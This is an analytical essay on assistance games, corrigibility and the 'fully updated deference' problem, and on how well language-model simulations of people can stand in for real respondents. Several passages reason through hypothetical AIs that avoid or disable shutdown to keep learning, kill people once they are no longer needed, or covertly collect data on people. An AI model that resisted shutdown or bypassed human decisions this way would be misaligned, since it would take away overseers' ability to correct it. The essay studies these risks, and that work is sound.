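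This is good evidence that an AI uncertain about its goal can learn from watching people at a fairly large scale. It is weaker evidence about control. The assistant didn't replace the blocks that people removed, though it could have, but it had no off switch to disable. During training, the program also had the blueprint and could score every block correctly. Nobody has a blueprint of what humanity wants, and a wrong measure of the goal would recreate the problem that assistance games are meant to avoid.

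The experiment also shows an AI using records and living people for different purposes. The assistant learned how people build from 18 recorded sessions and a great deal of simulation. It needed the living player only to find out which house they wanted.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, another would be the assistant, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it couldn't be sure of the task from the first message. But the tasks and judgements would come from a dataset and other models, so the result would depend on how well those represented what people want.

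### Learning algorithms with guarantees

There is no proof that AssistanceZero will do well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for games that repeat many times. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the one in the last round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

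The difficulty is that the person's actions have two purposes, to earn reward and to inform the assistant. The action that earns the most reward in itself may give the assistant very little information. The two players also have to work out what each action means as they go, without agreeing in advance.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree at the start on how to translate sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T, and halving the shortfall per round takes about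 four times as many rounds. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with a shortfall that shrinks in this way.

The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. In each round, they must calculate the strategies a single planner would choose for both players, then carry out their own part. Real people don't do this. The assistant must also see the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant often sees only whether someone seems pleased.

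Another assumption is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so nothing the assistant does can change them. Neth and Russell both worry that an AI might find it easier to change people's preferences than to satisfy them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an assistant faces fundamental limits on what it can learn if preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

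Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, obtain a stronger result for a narrower class of games, in which the robot can identify the person's goal from a single action. They first show that a robot can become impossible to correct if it interprets people's actions as if those people were working alone.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, starting from a tower of two. For shape A, the next block must go beside the tower. Shape B needs one block beside the tower and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A and puts a block beside the tower. Someone who wanted B would have done the same about half the time, so if the robot's initial probability for A was b, it rises only to

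2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, the new probability that the person wants A is about 0.46, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that they wanted B. Whenever b is below one third, the person has no move that gets shape A built, even though the robot is uncertain and its only goal is to help.

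Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wants B and is thinking about the robot will put a block on top, because that rules out A, so a block beside the tower must mean A. The robot can then infer the goal from one move, and the person can get either shape built whatever the robot believed at first.

Some people won't be thinking about the robot, and if one of them wants B but happens to start at the side, they will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the method still gives people more control, because different actions now have different effects. This seems right for anyone who has had a chance to learn how the robot responds. The method also needs a distinct action for each goal, which is easy to arrange for two shapes and much harder for everything a person might want.

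## Whether an AI that has learned human goals still needs people

Once the robot in the block-building example knows which shape the person wants, it could finish building without the person. A superintelligence might likewise learn human goals well enough to pursue them without people. If people matter to it only as evidence about its goal, they could stop mattering to it once it has learned that goal.

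Russell and others who favour assistance games see little danger in an AI no longer needing to learn from people, because by then it would know what people want and be working towards it. Critics reply that an AI can finish learning and still be wrong about what people want, and that it would then have no reason to let anyone correct it.

### Fully updated deference

The critics' main argument is that an AI that is uncertain about its goal will stop deferring to people once it has learned all it expects to learn from them. The argument appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to write.

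The AI in the example thinks its true goal is one of three, all equally likely, and believes that people know which. It starts pursuing one, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It infers that the goal it is pursuing is wrong, which leaves two equally likely possibilities, paperclips and staples. If it shuts down, people will pursue whichever is right.

Suppose the AI could make 100 units of either product. An even mixture would contain 50 units of the right one. If people would make 60 units of the right one by themselves, the AI does better by shutting down. If they would make only 30, it does better by making the mixture. Arbital considers the second case more likely for paperclips and staples, but points out that a wider range of possible goals favours shutdown. With 1,000 possible goals, an even mixture would contain only 0.1 units of the right product, and people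 could easily make more than that.

So far, uncertainty works as Russell hopes. But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal by itself.

| What the AI does | Two possible goals | 1,000 possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an even mixture | 50 | 0.1 |
| Shuts down and leaves the job to people | 60 | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns the goal, then acts alone | 100 | 100 |

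The last row should be slightly lower, because learning takes some effort. Learning still beats shutdown however uncertain the AI is at the start, provided that the AI can resolve the uncertainty. The AI gets the information and still makes the decision itself, which is how Neth distinguished listening from deferring.

The off-switch game leaves this option out, because the person's decision is the robot's only source of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. In the earlier example of a project that people want with probability 0.6, deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time has an expected value of 5.08. Disabling the switch and studying people until the robot was certain whether they wanted the project would have an expected value of 6, so even a robot that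 only aims to help could gain up to 0.92 by bypassing the person's decision.

An AI that is still learning also has a reason to avoid shutdown if it expects to know more later, because shutdown would prevent it from using that knowledge.

Developers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn which goal is right by watching people. But the AI was willing to shut down only because it thought that what people do depends on the right goal, and if that is true, it can learn about the goal by watching them. If no evidence could resolve the AI's uncertainty about its goal, it averages over the possibilities. An AI that gives paperclips and staples a probability of one half each, and expects to learn nothing more, acts as if its goal were half paperclips and half staples.

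Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it that if it destroys them now, it will never be sure of the colour. It asks them, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The AI cared about a human preference and needed people to find out what it was, but it no longer needed them once they had answered.

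### Whether this is an objection to goal uncertainty

One reply is that the AI in the table avoids shutdown because it expects to give people more of what they want by staying on. If it is right, people lose only the chance to decide. Otherwise, its beliefs about people are wrong, and developers should improve those beliefs. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is just the familiar difficulty of learning human goals correctly.

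This seems largely right but not very reassuring. An AI's uncertainty about human goals makes up for developers' mistakes only while the AI still has something to learn. After that, the outcome depends on whether the learning procedure gives the right answer given all the evidence it could get, and nobody has shown how to build one that does. Someone who had such a procedure might do better to run it and inspect the result before giving the AI any power.

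There is more reason for optimism if learning will not end for a long time. Developers could then keep improving their models of human error as AI improves, and might always stay far enough ahead.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in comments published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell said that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if it had ruled out every better one from the start. He argued that if it missed the exact truth but still gave people 99.9% of what a perfect AI could, they would probably be much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that, under any learning rule anyone knows how to write down, the AI's final estimate of human values would be so far off that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. He added that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which may be long before it is certain.

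Russell's 99.9% refers to how good the result is, not how accurate the AI's beliefs are. A small error in those beliefs could still lead to a very bad result if they left out something people can't live without. But Yudkowsky hasn't shown that every learning rule would lead to such an error.

Russell also pointed out that avoiding shutdown in order to keep observing is itself an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line. A robot that wasn't sure people would allow this would ask first. This argument works if the robot can learn something from people's objections that it couldn't learn in another way. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have plenty of other ways to learn it.

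### When the starting assumptions are wrong

An AI that learns by the usual rules of probability can't discover a goal that it ruled out at the start. Its new probability for a goal H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and if P(H) is zero, the result is zero whatever the evidence is. Suppose an AI thinks that people must want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When they scream at it to stop making blue paperclips, it concludes that they want one of the other two. More screaming won't lead it to the idea that they want none of them.

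The error can be subtler than that. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a person's goals depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The AI knows these probabilities but not the value of θ. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

In 10% of cases, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The AI then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action regardless of what the person recommends or what it learns about θ. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no other case is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the person does.

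Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to follow it. If developers program the AI to obey the instruction regardless of its calculations, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI ignores the advice. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the AI can avoid situations where people can shut it down, the faulty version will avoid them, and the average becomes negative again.

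This AI could learn θ perfectly and still cause a disaster, because it misunderstands how θ relates to the person's goals. Carey concludes that theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise argues that the case for deference holds only for an AI whose uncertainty is well founded, since an AI that considers its goals settled will see human intervention as interference.

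### Information that an AI could not collect once and for all

People's goals change, so what the AI has learned about those goals goes out of date. The argument so far has left this out by assuming that goals are fixed. In the earlier case, people had a 1% chance of changing their minds each year, and one year after they had said yes, a new answer was worth only 0.08. After ten years, the AI is only about 91% sure that they still want the project, and a new answer is worth about 0.73. So even a very well-informed AI would have a reason to consult people now and then, though it could do this with a survey and still make the decision itself.

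Some preferences don't exist until people meet a new situation. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an assistant trained to obtain consent, which at the time of training means a user's explicit approval. The assistant becomes part of its users' lives and wins their trust, and they begin to approve things they would never have approved without that relationship. When the assistant was trained, nobody had needed to decide whether this kind of approval counts as consent, so the training data can't contain the answer. An AI in this position needs people to think about the new question, or at least a very good prediction of what they would conclude.

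An AI can also learn only so much from people's choices. In the off-switch game's model of fallible people, the probability that someone approves an action depends only on the ratio U/β, where U is how much the action is worth to them and β is how irrational they are. Someone who approves an action 73% of the time might care a little and choose fairly carefully (U = 1, β = 1), or care ten times as much and choose much less carefully (U = 10, β = 10). An AI could not tell which was true even if it watched the person make the same choice a million times, but it would need to know in order to weigh this person's wishes against someone else's.

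Spizzirri makes this point more broadly, arguing that no amount of behaviour can show what people ought to value, as opposed to what they chose. A person who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep conviction, a passing whim or a misunderstanding, or trying to influence the AI.

If observing more of people's choices can't resolve an AI's uncertainty about their goals, the AI gains nothing by collecting more examples and will average over the possibilities that remain. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the AI's conclusions about people, but it gives little reason to expect the AI to keep studying them. To learn more, the AI would need an assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals, and at first that assumption has to come from its developers.

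People may not have a complete set of goals for an AI to learn. Benavoli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to describe human preferences with a single precise utility model. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can't always be measured on one scale. In an assistance game, the AI is uncertain which utility function people have but assumes they have one. If Berlin was right, some conflicts between values have no correct answer for an AI to discover, so somebody has to choose how to resolve them.

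### Authority

An AI could collect all the facts about these conflicts and still leave the choice to people because they have the right to decide, rather than because of what they know. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "deference" in a sense that includes this. An AI may defer even if it believes it has a better understanding than people do of what is right, or of what they will later prefer. *ARCHES* also warns against too much deference. If an AI that runs a city's electricity grid let a single person shut it down, many people could suffer or die.

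People may also value making a decision for its own sake, and an AI that serves their preferences would have to take this into account. Suppose the AI is 99% confident that people want the +10/−8 project, and they give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.82 and deferring is worth about 8.90. If people value deciding for themselves at 0.92 or more, deferring becomes the better choice. The AI can be completely certain that people value this, so it still has a reason to defer when it has nothing left to learn. A large enough expected loss from human mistakes would outweigh that reason. An AI would also lack the reason if its model of human preferences left out the value people place on deciding.

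Developers could instead build human authority into the AI directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an AI maximising a single stream of reward can't meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. It proposes giving the AI several objectives in strict order of priority, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives. This resembles Benavoli and colleagues' proposal to give shutdown instructions absolute priority.

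An AI that has learned people's goals still needs information from them because their goals change, some of their preferences are unformed, and their choices can be ambiguous. People also want to make decisions themselves. An AI has to learn that they want this, but the wish also gives them authority over the decision. When values conflict and no answer is correct, that authority is the only remaining reason to involve them.

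Spizzirri thinks any statement of human values will fail once it stops changing in response to the world it governs, a condition he calls "closure". Retraining an AI on newer ratings just replaces one fixed target with a more recent one. He considers Russell's approach an improvement because it includes uncertainty, but says it still relies on a fixed idea of what human preferences are like. He would prefer an AI whose values develop through continuing interaction, but accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible.

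His argument gives people a reason to stay involved, but it doesn't show that an AI would want them to. He also thinks asking people about every decision would be impractical, and that each answer would again show only what someone chose. So by his own reasoning, frequent questions wouldn't be enough.

### How often a learner has to ask

Mathematicians can make the question more precise by asking how quickly an AI could stop consulting people without becoming dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The mentor always follows the same policy, which needn't be perfect. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is their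 product. The agent never sees these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

The AI can also apply what it has learned to similar situations. If the mentor's choice is safe in one situation, copying it in another reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The goal is to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking the mentor about a shrinking share of situations.

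Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

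Suppose there are a million situations and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the agent's chance of getting through them all is roughly 1 in 77,000. Asking once in every section would solve this problem. But the sections can become smaller as the series gets longer, so the agent can never ask about enough of them.

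The result is much more encouraging if the mentor follows a simple enough kind of rule. An agent learning when a driver brakes, for instance, may only need to find the distance at which the driver starts braking. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for rules that a machine could learn by ordinary methods if mistakes weren't catastrophic. It mostly acts on what it has learned, but it occasionally asks the mentor at random, and also asks whenever a situation is too unlike those it has asked about. Both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero.

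They may fall very slowly, though. If n numbers describe each situation and T is the length of the series, the guaranteed rate of asking falls roughly as

T^(−1/(4n+2))

Halving the rate takes 64 times as many situations with one number and about four trillion times as many with ten. This is only an upper limit, and a better algorithm might ask fewer questions. But the total number of questions this algorithm asks keeps growing, even as they become a smaller share of its decisions.

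*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible. An agent might face two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever, and be unable to tell which is which without help. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's performance and still become self-sufficient.

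The stated aim of this research is to make agents self-sufficient, so it gives some support to the view that people become less useful as teachers over time. However, the mentor in this research follows a fixed policy, while real people change their minds. If the mentor changed the rule in every new situation, past answers would be useless and the agent would have to keep asking. The agents also ask because their designers programmed them to, so the theorems show how much a cautious AI would need to ask rather than how much a superintelligence would want to.

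### Asking without any doubt about goals

An AI can be made to ask for human input even if it isn't uncertain about human goals. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a setup in which an AI with a fixed way of acting proposes each action. A control layer decides whether to act on the proposal or ask a person, who decides at the same time whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the control layer asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

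Overman and Bayati prove that under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the person doesn't lose by it. One condition is that the AI's and the person's incentives fit together in a particular way. Another, the "ask-burden" assumption, rules out cases in which the person benefits from simply being asked, including those in which the person values having a say. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward, but that makes the result unsurprising, since whatever benefits one then benefits the other.

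The researchers tested the idea in a small grid world. After a program had learned an efficient route to a goal, they put lava in its way. The program and a simulated person shared a reward that included penalties of 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. On a single step, asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of entering lava by at least 0.4 percentage points. The simulated person didn't know the route and picked a random action that avoided the lava. After training, the pair avoided the lava every time, and asking and overseeing had each fallen from about 50% of steps to 28%.

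In a more realistic test, one copy of a language model played the AI and another played the person in office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Across ten training runs, the AI asked the person at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. This is a good result, but no real people took part, and the researchers had decided in advance which steps were risky.

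The AI in this game is never uncertain about what people want. It asks because danger carries a penalty and only the person can prevent it. The person contributes information because they can see the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that even if a robot knew people's goals exactly, people might still know a crucial fact about the world. But the AI in this game depends on the person partly because the researchers never let it learn a safer route. An AI that could learn to avoid lava by itself would have less reason to ask.

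### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Astral Codex Ten suggests that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. Researchers could test this with an assistant like the one in Minecraft. They could pair it with a player whose goal its model rules out, and see whether it keeps accepting the player's corrections or starts treating them as careless mistakes. They could then let it learn until new evidence hardly changed its predictions, and give it an off switch that it could disable. If it disabled the switch while pursuing the wrong goal, that would support Yudkowsky's worry. If it accepted correction and left the switch alone, that would be weaker evidence for Russell, because a building game offers few ways to evade human control.

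A proof that some learning procedure always finds the right goals would settle more of the question. The example with U and β suggests that such a proof would need an accurate account of how people make mistakes, so some of the evidence would have to come from psychology. Long-term studies of how people's preferences change could also show how often an AI would need to check those preferences.

None of this would determine how much authority people should keep over an AI that reliably chose better than they did. Surveys could measure how much people value deciding for themselves, but an AI would act on the results only if its goals gave it a reason to.

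## Whether a model of people could replace people

An AI doesn't have to ask people what they want if it has a model that predicts their answers. It might build the model from records or brain scans. Some expect such a model to make people dispensable as informants. For that to happen, the model would only have to be good enough for whatever the AI is deciding, not perfect, which the complexity of human society probably rules out. Those who disagree have to show that living people would supply something that the model gets wrong and that makes a difference to the AI.

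In the earlier example of a project that needs people's cooperation, a perfect answer was worth 3.2 to an AI that was 60% confident that they would say yes. A simulation that was right 80% of the time would be worth 1.36 by itself, so asking people as well would add at most 1.84.

Researchers have begun to measure how good models of people are, mostly by having language models answer surveys and take part in psychology experiments in people's place. The results depend heavily on whether a study tests averages or individuals, and on whether the questions are familiar or new.

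### Predicting individuals

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Repeating everything except the interview two weeks later showed how consistent their answers were.

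The researchers originally made their predictions with GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. They gave it information about one person at a time and withheld the answers it had to predict. These are the results for the General Social Survey:

| Source of the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
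| Claude, knowing only demographics such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation's 72.8% is about 92% of people's own consistency, but that ratio overstates how close it comes to the person, because giving everybody the same answers would score 59.3%. The best-informed version of Claude closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and the version that knew only demographics closed about a twentieth.

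Claude did much worse on the economic games. Given people's interview and survey answers, it had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played the games again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. Some of the researchers have a stake in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they did the initial analysis before the company existed.

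*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of "digital twins", language models given extensive information about a particular person, in this case answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, these twins had matched people's answers about 88% as well as people matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation.

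A twin's score depended on how close its answers came to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%. A model that knew only demographics scored 74.6%, and one that knew nothing about the person scored 73.4%. The twins were somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher than whom, but their answers' correlation with people's real answers averaged only 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

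These two studies probably got different results largely because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues often predicted attitudes from other attitudes, and about half the answers were either stated in the interviews or could be inferred from them. Peng and colleagues asked about things the earlier questionnaire hadn't covered. Their main results came from an older model, GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

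### Getting the average right

An AI might only need to know how common an opinion is, not who holds it. For example, knowing how many people would object to a project may be enough to decide whether it will meet resistance.

Models are better at predicting people in some settings. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4 predicted the 469 effects about as well as pooled human forecasts, and it also did well on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. But its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, who also notes that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

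More complicated results are harder for models to reproduce. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), three models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in 156 experiments, but only 46–63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

A twin can also reproduce an average while predicting almost nothing about how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people's answers. Changing the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and the twins' answers by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so another person's twin from that group would have predicted the answer about as well.

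This limits how many people the twins can replace. If the correlation between twin and person is ρ, adding a very large number of twins to a survey makes its average as precise as multiplying the number of real people by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is about 1.04, so adding a million twins to a survey of 1,000 people improves precision as much as adding about 42 more people. Twins could replace half of the people without losing precision only if ρ were above 0.71, and 90% of them only if ρ were above 0.95.

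Simulated opinion polls don't always get the average right either. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 simulated thousands of real survey participants from detailed profiles. Across nearly 300 questions, the results were off by an average of 12 percentage points.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its model's predictions of how groups would answer unseen questions had errors of about 4.5 points. Assuming that every group answered like its country as a whole gave an error of 5.6 points, so the model was only about one point more accurate.

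Simple comparisons like this matter because a useless model can appear accurate. If a real effect is 0.05 and a test accepts any prediction within 0.2 of it, a model that always predicts no effect will pass. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) recommends checking for this before running the simulation.

### New situations

The psychology model Centaur gives some reason to think that models of people can handle new tasks. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants and had the model predict each choice these people made from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised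 models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores. This test did not compare Centaur with how consistently people repeat their own choices.

Centaur also outperformed competing models when the experimenters replaced the spaceships in the story with magic carpets, and when they gave people three options instead of two. On logic problems, a kind of task missing from its extra training data, it gave people's actual answers a probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. But all of these tests were psychology experiments with a limited set of answers.

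*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the mind behind it, and would fit any data with enough regularity. This might not matter to an AI that only wanted predictions, but it would matter if the world changed so much that the old regularities no longer held.

Several results suggest that this is a practical problem. People tend to keep an option that is already selected for them. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment, but not in a new one, so they may have been reproducing text about people in their training data. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models matched how people changed their minds only when the models started from realistic opinions, and the match got steadily worse as the starting opinions became less realistic.

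Simulated surveys can also be inaccurate about current events. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares real and simulated approval of President Trump. Real approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but simulated approval was 46% both times. The average error was also 12 points on more than 120 questions that Pew had asked in earlier years, so unfamiliar events can't be the whole explanation. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report simulated approval of Trump within 2.1 points of the real figure, but errors of up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work for a company that sells surveys of real people, so their commercial interest is the opposite of Simile's.

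More human data can improve transfer. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions matched people's answers 36% better in studies not included in its training.

### Recurring errors

Simulated people are too alike. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), about 98% of simulated Americans thought that China benefited more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of real Americans. None of the simulated people wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, though 11% of Americans do. An AI worried about resistance would particularly need to know about people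 with strong minority views, and these simulations leave many of them out.

The errors also differ between groups. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Pew found an average error of 16 points for Republicans and under 14 for Democrats, and 15 points for Black Americans compared with 12.5 for white Americans. Some simulated answers were close to stereotypes. In them, 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the football World Cup, but the real figure was 43%.

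Simulated people also know too much. Nearly all of Pew's simulated people could identify a right that the First Amendment protects, but only about half of real Americans can. In the economic games run by Park and colleagues, Claude's choices were closer to the most profitable ones than people's were.

Newer models have reduced these errors only unevenly. On new questions in the European study, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 3.7 for the slightly older Opus 5, but Opus 5.5 was worse at predicting the direction in which groups differ. Given only demographics, Opus 5.5 understated the variety of people's answers more than GPT-4o had. Wang and colleagues compared six models and concluded that newer ones don't reliably reduce the number of real people a study needs.

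Better information about each person has helped more clearly. When Park and colleagues added interviews and survey answers to the demographics, the variation in Claude's answers rose from 70% to 87% of the variation among real people, and seven of the eight distortions they measured shrank by about half. The exception was Claude's tendency to play the games too rationally. For now, improving a model of people mostly requires collecting more information from them.

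### Checking the model against people

Researchers found all these errors by comparing simulated answers with real ones. An AI would also have to check its model of people against real people to tell whether the model was right, at least until further checks stopped changing it.

Suppose an AI wants to know the average answer to some question, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1. The AI loses 10,000 times the squared error of its estimate, and asking one person costs it 1. It starts with a simulation that is as accurate as the average answer of ten people, which is roughly how good Peng and colleagues found their twins to be. After also asking m people, and combining their answers with the simulation in the best way, its expected squared error is

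1 / (10 + m)

| People asked so far | Expected squared error | Gain from asking one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 23.8 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 3.9 |
| 89 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 0.0100 | 0.99 |

The AI stops after 90 people because asking another would not be worth it. Without the simulation it would have asked 100, so the simulation has replaced ten people. If the stakes were a million times higher, the AI would ask about 100,000 people, which is still a tiny share of humanity.

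A simulation with a typical error of 0.1 standard deviations would be as good as starting with answers from 100 people, and the AI wouldn't ask anyone. But it would need evidence that its simulation was that accurate, which would have to come from earlier checks on similar questions. Those checks are weaker evidence when a new question is less like the old ones.

Checks also go out of date. If average opinion typically shifts by 0.2 standard deviations in a year, the AI's squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.05, as if it had asked only 20 people, and it has to ask about 80 more to get back to 0.01. If opinion typically shifts by only 0.03 standard deviations, it has to ask about eight more. The AI can therefore stop checking for good only if people stop changing, if they change in ways it can predict, or if it no longer cares about the answer.

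It also matters which people the AI checks its model against. Wang and colleagues point out that a correction learned from one group may not hold for another. An AI that kept a few thousand captives for calibration could learn a lot about captives, but it would have trouble using them to predict how free people would behave. If it needed to predict free people, it would have a reason to leave people free, but it wouldn't have that need if it had made everyone captive.

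The checks needn't involve talking to anyone. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as how they use their computers, which a company can collect in the background. An AI could collect such records too, and people might never know they were still useful to it.

### How much this says about a superintelligence

The language models in these studies had at most a few hours of information about each person and no brain scans. A superintelligence might have years of recordings and a much better theory of how minds work. Wang and colleagues say their results describe the systems they tested, not the best that any twin could do. Even people's own consistency isn't an upper limit on accuracy, because a model that understood why someone would change an answer could predict the new answer better than the earlier one does.

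Good results on surveys wouldn't show that a model could replace people, either. A superintelligence would probably change how people live, and nobody has data on how people behave in the world it would create. It could experiment on its simulations, but the results would depend on the assumptions it had built into them.

In his argument about complexity, Tom Dekan also raised the possibility that a detailed enough simulation of a person would itself be a person. In that case, an AI that switched to simulations would still be using people, and could copy or delete them as it liked. But a model can predict a person fairly well without being anything like one. Park and colleagues also tried decision trees, a simple statistical method that sorts people by a series of questions about their other answers. Trained on other participants' answers, the trees predicted 72.6% of General Social Survey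 answers correctly, almost exactly the same share as Claude did with the interviews and survey answers combined.

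## Whether AI can keep improving without human data

Language models learned about chemistry, law and programming, as well as about people themselves, from human writing. Developers then improved the models with demonstrations, ratings and grading criteria that people made for the purpose. An AI that could improve only by learning from people would have a strong reason to keep people around, but one that could improve in other ways might need human teachers only at the start.

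### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. They give no figures for this, and people can always write more. They also argue that imitation alone can't lead a system to a theorem nobody has thought of, however much human data it has, because the theorem isn't in any human record.

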